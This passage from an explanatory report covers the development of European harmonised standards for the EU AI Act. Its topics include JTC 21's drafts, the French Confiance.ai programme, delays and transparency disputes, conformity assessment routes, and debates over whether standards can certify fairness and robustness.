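|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Public enquiry | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Experts reviewing over 400 requests to reconsider decisions | In development |
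| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 | One draft, with an enquiry planned for 23 January | Three drafts in development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for 11 February | Not listed |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Working draft out for comment | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Rewrite under way | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft due by early 2026 | In development |
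| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft due by early 2026 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry planned by February 2026 | In development |

"In development" can mean a rough draft or a text awaiting its final vote, so the July list does not show how close a standard is to completion. The other European standard on its list of publications sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists need, a topic outside the ten in the Commission's request.

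JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how all these standards fit together. It will explain terms and relationships but contain no requirements. The guide's convenor is Patrick Bezombes, the Frenchman who was the committee's vice-chair in 2024, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. StandICT.eu is an EU-funded project that supports standards experts.

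### The trustworthiness framework

The standard closest to Confiance.ai's work is prEN 18229, the AI trustworthiness framework. In the December 2025 plan, it covered five of the ten requested topics: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes it as an entry point to the more detailed standards. The standard is meant to contain shared terms, general requirements for all sectors, and a method for adapting them to a particular use.

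The framework is also meant to clarify who must meet each requirement and at what stage of a system's life. Braunschweig's 2022 list of attributes did not assign them to anyone. Assigning them matters in a standard because one company's duty often depends on another's. A recruiter can't sensibly overrule a hiring program without knowing what its scores mean and where it tends to fail, and only the provider can supply that information. The drafters also have to match the Act's legal roles, such as "provider" and "deployer" (the organisation that uses the system), to the roles that engineers recognise.

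The topics in the Commission's request only partly overlap with the three groups of properties in Braunschweig's 2025 slides. Robustness, accuracy (his "precision") and transparency appear in both. JTC 21 deals with much of fairness in its separate draft on bias. It also has a draft on environmental impact, which the Commission did not request. Privacy has no topic of its own in the request. The request includes logging and human oversight, which are not among Braunschweig's properties. They help people notice and correct a failure, but a system can have both and still perform badly.

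*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published shortly after the Act's adoption, describes how precise such requirements could be. For logging, the JRC thought a standard could specify a minimum set of records, such as times, software versions and user actions. For human oversight, it wanted rules on how a provider selects its measures and tests whether they work, with people taking part where necessary. It doubted that any standard could prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, so it wanted standards to give criteria for choosing robustness measures and define the conditions under which providers test them.

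A standard of this kind would leave the weld inspector's manufacturer to set the permitted rotation of a photograph, for example at 10 degrees. The manufacturer would have to justify that limit and then test up to it, which the organisers of the 2025 competition did not do for shifts in position.

This approach is slightly at odds with the Commission's rule against arbitrary choices. If a standard is strict about procedure but leaves the numbers open, two careful providers may justify different thresholds for similar products. Reproducing their tests would confirm the results but not show which threshold was right. The JRC expected more specific standards to help with some kinds of system, and prEN 18281 on computer vision is the obvious one for cameras.

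Robustness has the least certain place in the programme. Between December 2025 and July 2026 the framework went from two parts to three, covering logging, transparency and human oversight respectively, and the part on accuracy and robustness disappeared from the Luxembourg list. The list is incomplete, so JTC 21 may have moved the text elsewhere, and the Act still requires accuracy and robustness. An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks, but it gives no presumption of conformity by itself. One of its parts, still at the ballot stage in December 2025, explains how to select and apply statistical methods for assessing robustness.

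### AFNOR's part

France prepared for this work early. AFNOR published its roadmap for AI standards under the Grand Défi in March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act and three months before CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21. The roadmap identified priorities that French experts then pursued in JTC 21. Hub France IA cites a text on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and a catalogue of risks as examples of texts that France was influencing.

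The first seems to be the trustworthiness framework. The second may be the risk catalogue that ETUC mentions. If so, the operational group set aside earlier contributions to it in order to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. France may have influenced which subjects JTC 21 took up, but these sources do not show which clauses came from French experts.

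AFNOR also had to find people to draft the standards. In October 2022 it began a 16-month project with Hub France IA, supported by the start-up association France Digitale, to explain AI standards to French companies and recruit some of them to help with the drafting. The launch meeting and workshops drew 251 attendances, including repeat attendances by the same people. The organisers rated AI users' knowledge of regulation as insufficient and their knowledge of standards as nil. They weren't alarmed that users knew nothing about standards, because users don't design the systems.

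Small firms struggled to work out which documents applied to them, and participants worried that horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors, would overlap with vertical ones for a single industry or leave gaps between them. Many start-ups had not set aside the resources to follow the subject. Drafting a standard takes far more time than attending an online workshop, so interest in the workshops did not guarantee new experts for JTC 21. By late 2025 AFNOR was preparing EU-funded training for current and prospective members of the committee and asking them what obstacles they faced.

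### The 2022 conference and Confiance.ai's contribution

On 10 March 2022, during France's presidency of the EU Council, Confiance.ai, AFNOR and the industry association BDVA held a conference on European leadership in AI. CEN and CENELEC's account of it focuses on a round table chaired by their director general, Elena Santiago Cid. The other speakers came from the Commission, France Digitale, the data company Dawex and the European data initiative Gaia-X. They agreed that standards could help new technologies spread, that small firms should join the work early, and that national, European and international efforts needed to fit together. These points are uncontroversial, and the account does not mention any specific standard or Braunschweig.

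At the time, the programme mainly offered industry software. ActuIA reported in 2022 that Confiance.ai, with a budget of €45 million over four years, would help manufacturers apply the future Act by giving them a technical environment for building trustworthy AI. Yves Nicolas, deputy chief technology officer of the partner company Sopra Steria, said it had already evaluated explainability and robustness on several business cases.

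The programme's 2022 white paper contained a taxonomy and a set of key attributes for describing trustworthiness, the sort of material a committee can use to define terms. The second edition, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), described the exchange with regulation as "bidirectional", but its summary does not name a JTC 21 draft or clause that resulted from that exchange.

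The committee's rules make it hard for outsiders to identify a proposal from a Confiance.ai partner. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without permission. Even on the internal platform, an expert's entry names the national body that appointed them but not their employer, so the proposal would look like a French one.

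Criteo describes Braunschweig as co-editor of the European standard on AI risk management, which is the most direct public link between him and a JTC 21 text. The standard would be prEN 18228, which was still in development in July 2026. An editor has to write what the committee agrees and can't simply import a research programme's ideas. None of the documents on JTC 21's progress, the conference or the white papers quotes him on the committee's work, so his opinion of it is unknown.

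### The delay and the new deadlines

The Commission has called the standards "long-overdue", according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. In 2024 the JRC blamed the delay on the difficulty of reaching consensus on new projects and their scope. In Copenhagen a year later, Commission officials attributed it largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations are plausible, and the second suggests that AFNOR was right to spend money on recruitment.

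Industry complains that companies cannot prepare for requirements whose technical details do not exist. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German digital association Bitkom asked for 24 more months before the high-risk requirements applied. It also wanted fewer standardisation projects, limited to what the Act makes mandatory, and more use of existing industry practice.

The EU granted part of this. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The adopted amendment instead sets later dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Requirements for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need outside safety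 checks apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. These delays of 16 and 12 months are much shorter than the 24 Bitkom requested.

The Commission has been less accommodating about existing practice, as its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 showed. The JRC explained that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people a system may harm. Adopting more international texts unchanged would have been quicker, but some would not have addressed that harm. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications to fill the gaps, though it might issue guidance.

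Trade unions, like small firms, also object to the cost of taking part. In slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) posted from a January event, ETUC argued that only "professional" standardisers could afford to participate. It can try to persuade national bodies to vote its way, but it does not have an expert in each of the 34 member countries. The Commission replies that EU grants mostly cover the costs of the organisations representing workers, consumers, small firms and environmental interests. ETUC's grant averages €366,000 a year for standards work on all subjects, or about €11,000 for each national body it would need to follow. That would not pay for an expert in each country, and the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of participation remain obstacles.

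Small firms also worry about a planned overhaul of the EU's general law on standardisation. SMEunited, which represents them, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. The price of standards may become less of a problem. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose certain harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this duty for standards it has cited, but not for drafts.

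### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

Corporate Europe Observatory, the lobbying watchdog, took a different complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, and that people who help write rules with legal effect should not work anonymously. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, have consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

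The European Commission cited a 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because a consultant with undisclosed corporate clients might well count as independent, and outsiders can't check because the results are on the members-only platform. A headcount is also a poor measure of who has the time to draft. Still, civil society holds some positions of responsibility. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

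The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude AI providers, and with them much of the expertise that the committee lacks. This is a good argument against banning companies with an interest in the outcome, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which companies they are. The Commission replied that disclosing minutes and drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards, and that a draft has no legal effect before citation. CEN and CENELEC said that the public enquiry, a JTC 21 website and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers, went beyond their usual efforts.

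These answers did not fully satisfy the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. In her letter of April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee. But she noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, leaving open whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and participant lists. She asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

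The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). She still asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published two days later.

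## Assessing conformity, and what a standard can and cannot guarantee

Even if a provider applies a standard that the European Commission has cited, someone must still check that the system meets the law. For most high-risk AI systems, the AI Act gives this job to the provider. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system, which allows the provider to sell it anywhere in the EU.

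### The assessment routes

The kind of system determines who does the checking and how much harmonised standards matter.

| System | Who assesses it | What harmonised standards change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure and other listed uses | The provider | They give a presumption of conformity but don't change the route |
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body | They can spare the provider an outside assessment |
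| Products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires | They can preserve a manufacturer's right to assess itself |
| Machinery, cars and aircraft | Whoever that sector's law requires | They have no direct effect, though machinery makers can use them for now |

When a provider assesses its own system, the Act calls this internal control. It has three steps, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, an online copy of that part of the law:

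1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on robustness, human oversight and so on.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

No outsider takes part in internal control. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity, according to *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

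A provider of a biometric system, such as one that reads emotions from faces, may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, in full. Otherwise a notified body must assess both the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the police or the immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead. The rules for biometrics start to apply in December 2027. If the Commission has neither cited standards nor written common specifications by then, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment.

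For regulated products, the AI Act adds its requirements to the existing assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted text of the Digital Omnibus, rewrote this part of the Act. The assessment must now also cover the manufacturer's quality management system for AI. The amendment clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. Some product laws allow a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards to assess itself, and it keeps this option if it also applies standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. A manufacturer that did not apply them for even one requirement, such as robustness, would therefore lose the option.

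The amendment also moved machinery into the group with cars and aircraft, to which the Act applies only indirectly. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Much of the industry behind Confiance.ai will therefore face requirements like the Act's through the rules of its own sector. The status of Renault's AI weld inspector is still unclear, because it checks safety-critical welds but is not part of the car. Under the amended Act, AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people is.

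A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again or repeat its own assessment. Systems that continue to learn after sale are exempt as long as they change only in ways the provider set out in advance.

### Products, processes and management systems

A conformity assessment under the Act concerns a particular AI system. Companies can also obtain certificates for the way they work, and buyers can easily confuse the two.

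LNE, the French national testing laboratory, certifies the process by which a company develops AI, from design to maintenance after deployment. According to LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the certificate shows customers that a company controls the life cycle of its systems and follows best practice. An auditor might confirm, for instance, that the company tests every new version for bias, but customers could not learn from the certificate how the latest version performed on those tests.

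Two client statements in LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* show how confusion can arise. A manager at Colas, a road-building company, writes that certifying its Infracare product reassured potential customers. Those customers could easily have concluded that LNE had tested the product. Staff at the bank Crédit Agricole refer more precisely to a certified project method, which they call an essential step in preparing for the AI Act.

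An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the whole organisation, so it is further removed from the product. A maker of hiring software could hold both this certificate and LNE's and still sell a program that rejects good candidates over fifty. Neither certificate gives a presumption of conformity with the Act.

Confiance.ai also planned a Franco-German label with VDE, the German electrical engineering association. ActuIA reported that the label, which the partners had yet to create, would set guidelines on ethics, safety and responsibility and follow the coming AI Act standards. Such a label may reassure a buyer, but it does not change the Act's assessment routes.

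### Braunschweig and his co-authors on certification

In their 2022 paper, Braunschweig and colleagues gave Confiance.ai the aim of supplying methods and tools "to certify", rather than certified systems. This was partly because some partners could not share their data or network designs without revealing trade secrets. These partners would use the tools internally, and the programme would count it as a success if they could qualify their systems with them. Braunschweig and his colleagues thought these confidential cases might be almost more useful than the shared ones, because they would show whether the tools worked on systems they had not been designed for. This is a good test of the tools, but outsiders cannot see the results.

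For shared cases, the programme asked for source code, training data and an account of how the company had developed and validated the system. A car maker that buys a smart camera from a supplier has none of these. For such components, Braunschweig and colleagues expected to offer mainly good questions to ask the supplier, and fewer tools for answering them. The buyer would first have to state what it wanted to demonstrate and what evidence would be sufficient.

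The AI Act now gives some buyers more leverage. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and help it will give. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The duty does not apply directly to cars, so it would not help with the paper's example.

Braunschweig and colleagues write in the 2024 preface that test coverage is difficult to measure "in principle", a problem that remains even when nothing is hidden. Testers of conventional software can at least count how many lines and branches of a program their tests have run. A typical image classifier performs the same calculations on every photograph, so one test can run all its code and show almost nothing about how it handles other photographs. Measuring the share of possible inputs tested doesn't help either. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale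 image with 256 shades per pixel has 256^10,000 possible forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so even a million test images would cover a negligible percentage of them.

A standard can require a provider to choose its test images carefully and explain the choice, but it can't make the tests exhaustive. This is one reason to assess the organisation too. According to the preface, full trustworthiness can be expected only if the technical measures are accompanied by rules for the governance and processes of the organisations that develop and use AI. The Act similarly requires a quality management system, but its conformity assessment concentrates on the provider. The preface also includes users, which matters because an employer can misuse a hiring program that has passed every test.

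Both texts have several authors. Braunschweig has no known public statement of his own on the Act's assessment routes, on labels or on the limits of standards.

### The case for standards in critical industries

François Terrier of the CEA, one of Braunschweig's co-authors in 2022, makes the strongest argument for standards in his own *No Trust without regulation!* He argues that no one can certify any level of safety without regulation and standards, because a certifier needs something to certify against. Aviation, rail and nuclear power have long had both. Their engineers write down what a system must do and trace each requirement through to the finished software, so an inspector can check why any value in the program is there. The values in a neural network usually can't be traced back to requirements this way.

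Terrier puts some of his hopes in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property. In 1979 three computer scientists wrote that program verification was bound to fail, but certification procedures in several critical industries now recommend it. Engineers can state precisely what an aircraft's collision-avoidance system must do, and in principle they can check a neural network against that specification, although the calculations quickly become very large. Without such a specification, they can still prove that small, defined disturbances don't change the network's output. The CEA applied both approaches to a system concerned with broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. It proved that the system met its specification within a defined operating domain and withstood realistic disturbances.

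This is good evidence that some AI components can meet the demands of critical industries, but the approach has limits. A proof could establish that a network's classification of a weld stays the same in dimmer light, but not that the classification is right, because nobody has a formal definition of a sound weld in a photograph. Terrier notes that engineers concentrate on properties such as reliability and robustness, while people concerned with how AI is used care more about fairness and ethics. His argument is much more convincing for the properties engineers concentrate on.

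### Fundamental rights and thresholds

In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024), from Télécom Paris, accept that a standard can set a threshold for fire resistance. But the AI Act also uses standards and the CE mark to protect fundamental rights, which the EU had never done before. Gornet and Maxwell argue that no standard can certify respect for these rights, because whether someone has violated them depends on the context and is for a judge to decide.

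Their main example is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. It was unfair to African Americans by one measure and fair by another. To see how this can happen, suppose that 50 out of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in group B. In each group, a program flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do so. It looks equally accurate for both groups. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. Anyone who prescribes one of these measures in a standard is therefore making a choice about justice.

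They think a threshold would be worse because it would in effect permit some level of discrimination. They also worry about the CE mark, which consumers often take for a guarantee of quality, even though breast implants and glucose monitors with serious defects have carried it. If hiring software carried the mark, applicants might think an independent body had checked it for discrimination, when only the provider had.

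Gornet and Maxwell still want standards on fairness. These could list the known measures, explain how to calculate them and require companies to disclose the results, so that regulators and judges can compare systems. They should not prescribe the measure for a given use, set an acceptable level of unfairness or settle a trade-off between fairness and performance. This seems right in principle, but under internal control the provider will have to make those choices before the product goes on sale. A judge may see them only years later, if a rejected applicant ever finds out enough to complain.

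Gornet (2025) also criticises the drafting. For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, she analysed 436 AI ethics charters and interviewed members of JTC 21. She concludes that the standards bodies avoid hard choices by keeping their texts general, and so end up repeating the charters. She saw this risk particularly in the trustworthiness framework. She recommends concentrating on vertical standards, where the technology and context are known and the requirements can be specific. She finished the thesis in March 2025, before much of the redrafting, but the Commission's review that February had also found problems with the level of detail.

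### General methods and specific limits

Piercosma Bisconti and Marcello Galisai of Sapienza University of Rome agree that no threshold can suit every sector, but they would keep the horizontal standards. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* they propose two layers. Horizontal standards would set duties such as risk management and logging, along with families of tests. A "profile" for each sector would add the limits. A profile for software that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first might set the minimum share of urgent cases the software must catch. A railway profile could use the same family of tests with quite different limits, and laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

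Bisconti and Galisai also propose a different way to reproduce a test. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a second laboratory can't always expect identical outputs. Instead, it would check that the measured properties remain stable. It would first fix the random settings and software versions to get a baseline, then vary the conditions as they would vary in real use and report how much the results changed. The provider would collect the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to tests and states the remaining risk, and would update it whenever the model was retrained.

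The scheme deals well with Gornet's complaint about generality, provided that someone writes the profiles. The 2026 amendment partly provides for this by requiring the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their own product law together, but it contains no similar duty for hiring or education. The two layers also don't resolve Gornet and Maxwell's objection. A profile for hiring software would have to either set the acceptable gap between groups, which they think no standard should do, or leave the number to the provider.

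### A trial of self-assessment

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, the Graz researchers Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried out what a provider's self-assessment might involve. They assessed an art installation in which a camera reads a viewer's expression and the film changes in response. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research institute Fraunhofer, which covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. In this first attempt, they found that the catalogue gave the assessment a useful structure but took a lot of time. They could not fix the faults they found because nobody maintained the software any more.

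Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software for the next attempt, described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The rebuilt baseline recognised four emotions with about 54% accuracy, but further tests showed that its average confidence was only 27%, compared with the 25% that guessing among four options would give. This low confidence was not apparent from the accuracy figure in the documentation. The team then built a larger network, added images and labelled the faces by sex, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the improvement.

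The new version passed for reliability and fairness. The team did not assess the other four dimensions, in some cases for lack of time. The system passed even though its accuracy was 46% for people aged 70 and over, against more than 68% for younger people. The researchers could not find more training images of older faces, and they accepted the result because older people were not the installation's main audience. They also accepted a gap of almost 8 percentage points between racial groups. On blurred images, accuracy fell to 55%, below the 60% minimum for the system as a whole. If the confidence figure is an average over all answers, the new network is also overconfident, because that figure is higher than its accuracy.

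The trial supports both sides of the argument about standards. Structured questions led the team to find and fix real faults, as Terrier would expect. But whether the system passed depended on the team's own view of which gaps were acceptable, as Gornet and Maxwell would predict. Autischer and colleagues state that passing does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so without harmonised standards a commercial provider would need a notified body.

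### Generative AI

Confiance.ai did not address generative AI. The programme started before ChatGPT, with neural networks for images, time series and structured data, and planned to add video, audio and text later. Its methods work best when a system has a limited set of answers and engineers can describe its operating conditions. The weld inspector can give only three answers, and a tester can check whether each one is correct. A chatbot can write almost anything, and often no single answer is correct.

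Some of the methods should still apply. A company that uses a language model only to sort maintenance reports into ten categories can define the permitted inputs, measure errors and monitor the system much as Renault could. An assistant that writes freely and operates other software needs different tests. Bisconti and Galisai point out that harm can arise from how a generative model interacts with prompts and tools, so a single score provides little information. They recommend varied tests, including attacks by a team independent of the developers, and logs of every tool the model used and what it did with each one. They also suggest releasing a system in stages when its safe limits are unknown.

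Products built on large language models usually contain a hidden component, which the 2022 paper treats as a special case. Most companies that build these products buy access to the model and see neither its training data nor its code. If the product is high-risk, the supplier must agree with the company on information and technical access, and the EU's open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A hiring company can therefore insist on answers to the "good questions" Braunschweig and his co-authors had in mind, but it will still have to test for itself how the model treats its applicants.
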